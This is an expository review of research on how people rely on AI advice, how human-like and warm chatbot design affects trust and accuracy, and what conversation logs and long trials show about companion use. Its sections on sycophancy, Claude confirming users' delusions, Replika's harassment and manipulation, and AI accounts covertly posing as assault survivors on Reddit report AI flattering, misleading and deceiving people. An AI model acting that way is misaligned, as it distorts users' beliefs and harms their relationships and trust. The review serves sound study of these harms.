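Participants in Shaw and Nave's first study rejected only 7% of the correct advice they asked for. People rejected far more in an experiment on used cars. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to each judge whether the asking prices in 16 car listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing had photographs and technical details, and came with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose listings so that exactly 75% of the advice matched the judgement of three car experts.

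| Percentage of all trials | Followed | Overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 54.2% | 20.8% | 75% |
| Advice wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% | 25% |

Participants rejected about 28% of the right advice (20.8 out of 75) and followed about 61% of the wrong advice (15.3 out of 25), so they both underrelied and overrelied on it. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by the signal-detection index d′, was only about 0.3, somewhat below that of the lecturers who tried to recognise AI-written theses.

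How people received the advice may explain part of the difference from Shaw and Nave's study. In that study, people asked for help when they wanted it, so those who received an answer were probably ready to accept it. In the car experiment, the advice appeared beside every listing, including those on which participants already had a firm view. These participants also had more reason to trust their own judgement than most people solving a trick puzzle, because a price is partly a matter of judgement and they had all bought or assessed used cars before.

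Shaw and Nave recount mixed findings from earlier research. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people often become averse to algorithms after seeing them fail, while Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. But seeing errors doesn't always make people reject advice. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants who received pay and feedback followed more of the correct advice.

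In medicine, the evidence of underreliance is mostly indirect. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Such statements are weak evidence of what people do when the chatbot is free and they would have to wait three weeks to see a physician. Preferring the physician may also be sensible, since a physician can examine the patient.

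### When deferring makes sense

If an adviser is right more often than you are, and you can't tell which of its answers are wrong, you will be right most often by always following it. The car experiment supports this argument. Participants were right in 63.9% of trials (54.2% by following correct advice and 9.7% by overriding incorrect advice). Someone who always followed the advice would have been right in 75%. When participants overrode the advice, they were right less than a third of the time.

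The result is not unusual. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice, but they worry that people may not notice when they have deferred.

Whether people do better by always following an adviser depends on how accurate it is and how well they can spot its errors. In the car experiment, participants' own judgement would have beaten constant deference only if the adviser had been less than about 58% accurate, assuming they still followed right and wrong advice at the rates they actually did. People who are better at spotting errors should defer less. A participant who caught the same share of wrong advice without rejecting any right advice would have been right in almost 85% of trials.

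The argument also assumes that the adviser has the relevant facts. The participants and the model both had the cars' photographs and details. In the British medical trial, the models advised very well when they had the whole description but less well when they had only what people typed. The tenant's lease, which required sixty days' notice, was in her drawer, and even a chatbot with an excellent general record could not have made up for not knowing its terms.

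Average accuracy also treats all errors as equal. Suppose a chatbot tells people with a certain kind of headache to stay at home, and this is right for 98 of every 100. Someone who always follows it will be right 98% of the time, but two people in 100 will miss an emergency. If p is the chance that the advice is right, going to hospital anyway is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × harm of a missed emergency > p × cost of a needless visit

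With p at 0.98, ignoring the chatbot's reassurance makes sense only if the harm would be more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the doctor. A missed bleed around the brain is easily that much worse than an afternoon in a waiting room, but a missed cold sore is not. So a person can be right to follow a chatbot on most health questions and to ignore its reassurance on a few.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. For a dangerous complication of diabetes, for example, it advised being assessed within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

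A test of other models also found potentially serious errors. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report results from NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases. The best model, GPT 5.5, gave advice that could cause severe harm 8.9% of the time, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, did so 24.5% of the time. No patients acted on the advice in either test, so these are not rates of injury, but they do show that users can't assume a chatbot's mistakes will be small.

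Deferring to an AI adviser can also weaken the skills people need to work without it. Shaw and Nave cite a study in which doctors who used AI during colonoscopies appeared to become worse at performing them without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. But a calculation that looks at one decision at a time leaves out the risk that a doctor who follows the system today because it is better will be less able to catch its mistakes next year, or to manage when it is unavailable.

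Finally, advice that is worth following now may not be later. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot, or the market can change so that last year's car prices no longer apply. If the car adviser's accuracy fell from 75% to 55%, someone who always followed it would be right 20 percentage points less often, without any warning. People who judged as the participants did would be right about 57% of the time, but they would hardly notice the decline either, because they would disagree with the adviser in about 33% of trials instead of 30.5%. To detect the change, they would have to compare some of the advice with an independent valuation.

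## Experiments on human-like and agreeable chatbots

The experiments on advice did not vary how human the chatbot seemed, although critics of human-like design expect this to matter a great deal. By their reasoning, the man who took ibuprofen on Rosa's advice might have checked with a pharmacist if the advice had come from a nameless search box.

This view assumes that human-like design makes people anthropomorphise a chatbot more, and that anthropomorphising it makes them trust or rely on it more. Researchers can test the first step by randomly giving people a more or less human-like chatbot. The second step is harder to test because researchers cannot randomly assign how human a chatbot seems to someone. If people who see a chatbot as more human also trust it more, this may be because they like new technology and rate chatbots highly on everything.

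### From design to anthropomorphism

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, tested both steps with 3,500 people. Their first study examined what makes a chatbot seem human. In it, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions.

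Even so, 68% of participants rated it as somewhat or completely human-like. Most also rated it as intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and "conscious" (75%).

The last figure is surprisingly high. At about the same time, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. Some 43% chose 1, the lowest rating, and the median was 6. Nationality may explain part of the gap. In the ten-country study, people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. The wording probably matters too, because Colombatto and colleagues asked specifically about conscious experience, while someone who has just had a pleasant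 chat could take "conscious" to mean attentive.

Few participants seem to have thought about consciousness when judging how human the chatbot was. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked them to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More often, they mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers, and the human coders often disagreed about how to label them.

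The researchers used these answers to design a second study, in which 2,400 people in six of the countries each talked to one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version was presented as either human-like or machine-like, and was either more or less sociable. The human-like versions had a name such as Alex and an emoji of a person, used informal language, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The machine-like versions had a robot emoji and replied quickly and neutrally. The more sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable ones kept mainly to facts.

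Each change alone raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together raised them by 0.39. Designers can therefore increase anthropomorphism, but these changes did so only modestly and did not significantly affect how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed. The combined effect was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, where the samples of about 100 people per version were too small to detect a small effect.

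Chatbots also behave in human-like ways without being asked to. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, an automated test for 14 such behaviours, including saying "I", expressing empathy and claiming to have a body. One language model plays a user and holds 960 five-turn conversations with the chatbot being tested. Three models then label the chatbot's replies.

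The researchers tested four models from 2024 and found them very similar. All four said "I" and validated the user in more than half of their messages. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where users may be most inclined to see a relationship.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply, so a developer who tests only single replies would miss many of them. This does not show that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation goes on, because a rare behaviour that was equally likely in each of the five turns would still make about 80% of its first appearances after the first turn. Human-like behaviour was also more common directly after a reply that already contained some, which is better evidence of a build-up, although certain topics may invite such behaviour throughout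 a conversation.

To check whether these behaviours affect real users, the researchers had 1,101 people talk with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They instructed one version to show many of the behaviours and another to show few. People rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, and the second 3.25. This difference is about twice the one in the six-country study, perhaps because the conversations were longer and the two versions differed more.

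Descriptions of chatbots can also affect how people see them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to LLMs. But *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) found no such effect among 529 people when a news story used human-like instead of computational metaphors. A few metaphors may be too subtle to change how people see LLMs.

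### From anthropomorphism to trust

After the chat, participants in the six-country study played a game for real money. Each started with 100 points and could send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Someone who trusts the chatbot to share should therefore send a lot.

People who had talked to the most human-like version sent almost exactly as much as those who had talked to the least human-like one. The researchers could rule out a difference as large as a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically vary. Overall, self-reported trust did not rise significantly either. Human-like design led people to send more messages, but the chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged them.

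These results are strong evidence against a large, general effect of human-like design on trust in short, everyday chats, but weaker evidence about over-trust in advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, and someone who expects a chatbot to keep their money can still believe what it tells them about a rash. Participants also received no wrong advice to accept or reject, and they chatted about food, not illness or debt.

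The effects seemed to differ between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased self-reported trust and willingness to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the human-like presentation without the added sociability reduced both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. But they made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five would be statistically significant by chance alone. They describe the country results as exploratory.

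*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that warmth can increase trust, but much less than competence does. The 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, each talked to nine versions of a Gemini chatbot. For half of the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the others, they varied how well it recognised the user's feelings (cognitive empathy) and how much it seemed to share them (affective empathy).

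In a larger experiment, Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a bot name with a number, and wrote in a conversational or machine-like style. The writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, and the name had almost none.

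| Experiment | Comparison | Change in perceived human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Most and least human-like versions | +0.39 (5-point scale) | No significant change |
| AnthroBench check | Many and few human-like behaviours | +0.75 (5-point scale) | Not measured |
| Reani and colleagues | Fully human-like and fully machine-like adviser | +0.57 (7-point scale) | No significant change |
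| Kadambi and colleagues | Maximum and minimum warmth | +1.31 (7-point scale) | +0.60 |
| | Maximum and minimum competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| | Maximum and minimum cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| | Maximum and minimum affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |

The researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved, so its behavior caused the differences in the table. A trait that makes a chatbot seem more human does not necessarily make people trust it more. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without significantly increasing trust, while competence increased trust without making the chatbot seem significantly more human.

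Warmth increased trust in the study by Kadambi and colleagues but not in the six-country study. This may be because participants in the first study met every version of the chatbot and could compare them, which makes differences easier to notice. Nearly all of the increase also came between minimum and medium warmth, so people may distrust a cold chatbot without trusting a very warm one more than a moderately warm one.

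People who saw the financial adviser as more human-like also tended to trust its competence (a correlation of 0.39) and goodwill (0.59) more. Reani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that human-likeness increases trust, but they randomly assigned only the adviser's design, not how human-like people perceived it to be. Trusting an adviser may also lead people to see it as more human-like.

The experiments found no direct effect of design on trust, but they could have missed a small one. The conversational style raised perceived human-likeness by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation between perceived human-likeness and trust in competence were causal, that trust would have risen by only 0.18 × 0.39 = 0.07 standard deviations, less than half of what an experiment with 1,256 people can reliably detect. A large effect on trust is still unlikely for designs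 like these.

A human-like voice could have a stronger effect than text. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated LLM with or without speech. According to Reani and colleagues, participants who saw the LLM as more human-like also thought its information was more accurate.

### Which human qualities matter for advice

Trusting a chatbot's intelligence is different from believing that it has feelings, and Colombatto and colleagues studied how each relates to taking its advice. They used the judge-advisor design, in which participants answered 40 questions about the populations of pairs of countries and could revise their answers after seeing what they were told was ChatGPT's choice. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so the researchers could control it, and it was right about 62% of the time. When it differed from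 participants' first answers, they switched to it 58% of the time.

Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states, crediting it with far more intelligence (an average of 59 out of 100) than feeling (12). Those who rated its intelligence higher switched more often, while those who rated its feelings higher switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as more biased or unpredictable, at least on factual questions. People might trust an AI more for seeming to have feelings if the question were about a marriage.

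People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice. Frequent users of companion apps also tended to see it as more conscious, but they took less of its advice.

These links are only correlations, but the result for intelligence fits the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, in which competence had the largest effect on trust. However, neither study shows over-trust. The advice in the population quiz was about as accurate as the participants, so taking it barely changed their average accuracy, which was 62.7% before they saw the advice and 63.1% afterwards.

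### Warmer models make more mistakes

Human-like design can also mislead people by changing what a chatbot tells them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, using five models from 2024, including GPT-4o. They further trained each model on about 3,700 replies that they had rewritten in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then tested the warm and original versions on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

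The warm versions gave more wrong answers than the original versions, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The original versions were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

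*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but one trained to be warm might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. A frightened person could take that as encouragement to cough instead of calling an ambulance.

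The researchers tested several other explanations for the errors. When they trained two of the models on the same conversations in a colder tone, error rates changed little or fell, so extra training alone did not cause the errors. With one exception, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so most had not simply become less capable. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing two models to be warm, without extra training, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

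The warm models may make more errors because they learn from human writing, and people often soften hard truths to be kind. A user who trusts the warm and original versions equally will accept more wrong answers from the warm one. Human-like design could therefore increase overreliance even if it doesn't increase trust. No users took part in this study, so it can't show how many of the extra errors they would notice. Developers might avoid the trade-off by training a model for warmth and accuracy together.

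### Advice that takes the user's side

The warm models were sycophantic when they agreed with a user's false belief. Chatbots can also flatter people about their behavior, where there is often no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. In all of these posts, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

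The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such support affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that sided either with them or against them.

Participants who received the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by about 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The difference was 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes but only half a point in the real ones, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic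 replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. They rated its ability and integrity 6% to 9% higher than the critical chatbot's, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Many described it as "fair" or "honest", even though it had only repeated their view of the dispute. It mentioned the other person less often than the critical chatbot did, which may be one reason participants became less willing to make amends.

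In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, half of the replies were warm and personal and half were neutral. The tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on their willingness to make amends. In the other experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the supposed person more than the AI, but the advice affected their judgement to a similar extent in both cases. A chatbot can therefore persuade people that they did nothing wrong even when they are sceptical of it.

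These experiments can't show how far sycophancy moves people from the view they would have reached alone, because they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the live chats, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse, according to an earlier version of the paper under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty.

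Nobody independent had judged who was at fault in the real disputes either, so the critical chatbot, not the sycophantic one, would have misled any participant who had done nothing wrong. The imagined disputes are better evidence that sycophancy makes people's judgement worse, because participants took the place of someone the forum had already judged to be in the wrong. But all three experiments measured participants' intentions straight after the advice, not whether anyone later apologised to a friend.

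Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. Developers who train a model on such ratings can therefore unintentionally make it more sycophantic.

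## Studies of real use: conversation logs, online forums and month-long trials

People in these experiments talked to a chatbot for a few minutes, usually because a researcher paid them to. At home, someone may discuss a failing marriage with a chatbot every night for months, and nobody scores the answers. Researchers can study this kind of use by searching companies' conversation logs, following volunteers for weeks, or reading what people post online.

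### What companies find in their logs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a chatbot will distort what users believe, replace their moral judgements with its own, or take over decisions that depend on their values. The risk is almost zero when someone asks for a soup recipe, but considerable when a man asks whether his wife is a bad person and then sends her the break-up message the chatbot wrote.

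To protect privacy, models rather than people read the conversations. A small model discarded those with no bearing on these risks, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The resulting rates are rough, partly because the small model discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a model could meet that loose standard while rating many moderate cases as severe.

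Severe distortion of beliefs, such as confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

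The user usually brought a suspicion, the chatbot agreed emphatically ("CONFIRMED"), and the user built on the answer. The chatbot seldom invented the false belief itself. This resembles the sycophancy in the experiments, but some of these conversations ran to 50 exchanges or more.

A few conversations also contained signs of actual harm. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot wrote, and later told the chatbot "it wasn't me". Such cases are probably undercounted, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. But the model couldn't check the facts, so it could also count harm where there was none, for example if a woman said, correctly, that her former partner was following her.

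Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. This was true even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, though not when they seemed to regret something they had done. A company that relies on ratings to find harmful conversations will miss many users who don't know they have been misled. Training on such ratings could encourage risky replies, as it can encourage sycophancy. But when Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged risky replies.

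OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, reviewed them with outside mental health experts, and estimated how often such conversations occur on ChatGPT. It gives figures for both users and messages.

| What the company looked for | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: severe distortion of beliefs | 0.076% | Conversations |
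| Claude: signs that the user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Claude: signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations |
| Claude: user in a severely vulnerable state | About 0.3% | Conversations |
| ChatGPT: possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | Weekly users |
| ChatGPT: explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly users |
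| ChatGPT: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users |

Signs of emotional attachment appeared among 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time, or about 1.2 million people, as Platformer calculated. They appeared in only 0.03% of messages, so a company could truthfully publish a much lower figure by counting messages instead of users.

Even a small error rate can distort figures this low. Suppose that 0.05% of users were heavily attached to ChatGPT, and that the system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users. It would report a rate of about 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would have been flagged wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, compares it to testing for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

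The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people were in crisis before they opened it, and some may have felt better afterwards. Because the rate is weekly, it is also unclear whether the same 1.2 million people show signs of attachment every week. If different people do, the yearly total would be much larger.

Logs also rarely record what users did after the chat or whether they came to harm. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a person had asked for advice once or a hundred times that month.

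Outsiders see only what a company chooses to release. OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many conversations it examined or how often its system was wrong. Anthropic published its classification instructions, so other companies could choose to produce comparable figures for their own chatbots. Privacy is a good reason to withhold people's conversations, but not error rates.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

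OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to address some of these gaps by combining logs with a survey and a randomised trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations, mainly in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had each been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

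The researchers wrote 25 questions for a language model to answer about each conversation. Five covered broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. If one of these applied, the model also answered more specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey". The study covered about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. The majority rarely or never showed most of these signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would almost completely hide this small group.

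In a separate sample of about 400,000 logged conversations, most of the signs of emotional conversation were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to speak, which the researchers could not have learned from the logs alone.

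*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

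They measured four outcomes by questionnaire:

- loneliness
- socialising with other people
- emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life

At the same level of daily use, people in the voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

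Adjusting for time weakens these comparisons, because the assigned version also affected how long people talked. Daily use averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares text users who were unusually keen for their group with typical voice users. These users may differ in other ways, even though the researchers assigned the versions at random.

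In the best-known result, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

This link does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a set minimum. People who socialised less at the start tended to use it longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, but they could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. For example, a man whose wife leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for an hour each night, whether the chatbot worsens his loneliness, eases it or has no effect.

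The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialised slightly less, and the time of year could explain both changes.

### Larger and longer trials

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that tested whether a chatbot's manner affects people over time. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions. The coldest avoided any relationship with the user, while the warmest told jokes, claimed to have feelings and tried to become close. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

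At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people who used the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

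Kirk and colleagues worry about people who come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. They classified 23% of participants this way. That figure means little by itself, since a quarter of people would fit the pattern if wanting and liking were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other. The difference between versions is more informative, with one more person showing the pattern for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

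Using a warmer chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, was an estimated 0.04 standard deviations better with the warmer versions (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10). Any average effect over four weeks was therefore very small, although the warmer versions could still have harmed or helped a few vulnerable people.

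After a month, users of the warmer versions saw the chatbot more as a friend, and their belief that AI systems really are conscious was about 5 points higher. A single session had no such effect a month later. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design did not make a chatbot seem significantly more conscious after one short chat. Repeated contact may still have that effect.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

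In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The difference was small but still present two weeks after the break ended. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve, and they worked about as long as before.

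Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. Some 84% used it most often for productivity, although about four in five had used AI for social purposes at least sometimes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots replace small requests for help that also bring people together. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. If so, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier even if it doesn't seem human and its answers are all correct.

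However, the participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI may expect to feel more sociable. Those in the 14-day group could earn $80 for staying away from AI, compared with $5.71 in the other group. This may be why 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the other group. If the people who dropped out of the two groups differed in how lonely they were, that could explain some of the result. But about a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group had used AI anyway, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

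The trial also complicates the finding about heavy use. People who had been spending more time on AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, although they should have if every extra minute made them lonelier. Those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more.

Longer studies are less controlled. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, which the study links to spending less time with people. But the study did not assign people to use a companion, and 63% did not take the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

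A chatbot's agreeableness may also affect users over weeks. In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who used a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives.

### Screenshots from Replika users

Companion app companies rarely share their logs with outsiders, but users post parts of their conversations online. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected six years of posts, up to March 2023, from a Reddit forum for users of the companion app Replika. They used software to extract the text from users' screenshots and obtained 35,390 excerpts and posts from 10,149 people.

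They found harmful behaviour by Replika in 29.3% of this material and sorted it into six types: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations. Relational transgressions are the kind of wrongs that partners and friends commit against each other, such as manipulation. Most general lists of AI risks leave them out because such wrongs don't arise with tools like search engines.

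Zhang and colleagues also classified Replika's responsibility into four roles (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler), according to whether it started the harmful behaviour and how actively it took part. The distinction is useful to developers because an app that insults users unprompted needs a different correction from one that goes along with a user's plan to self-harm.

We can't conclude from the 29.3% that Replika behaved harmfully in nearly a third of its conversations, because people post screenshots of exchanges that are funny, touching or disturbing, and seldom of ordinary ones. The study also covered only about 0.1% of Replika's more than 10 million users. The excerpts are still good evidence of what kinds of harm occur, including some that people might be too embarrassed to describe in an interview.

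### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Unlike Replika's users, members of another Reddit forum, r/ChangeMyView, did not know they were talking to a program. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts comment in these debates without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments.

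The accounts posed as particular people, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The false identities gave readers a reason to believe the claims, as did the invented mother who reviewed the holiday flat.

According to a draft of the results quoted by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judging by how often people marked their view as changed. The draft also said that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This is evidence that AI comments can pass unnoticed among people who read closely enough to argue back, although some readers may have had doubts and not mentioned them. The comparison with human comments is also uncertain, since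 many people comment in passing and may not try as hard to persuade.

A later experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found a much smaller effect. Some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Users of r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments, so they may be much easier to persuade than people using a chatbot for something else.

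The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. According to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They could also have pointed out that warning users would have changed what they wanted to measure, because people who expect an AI look for one.

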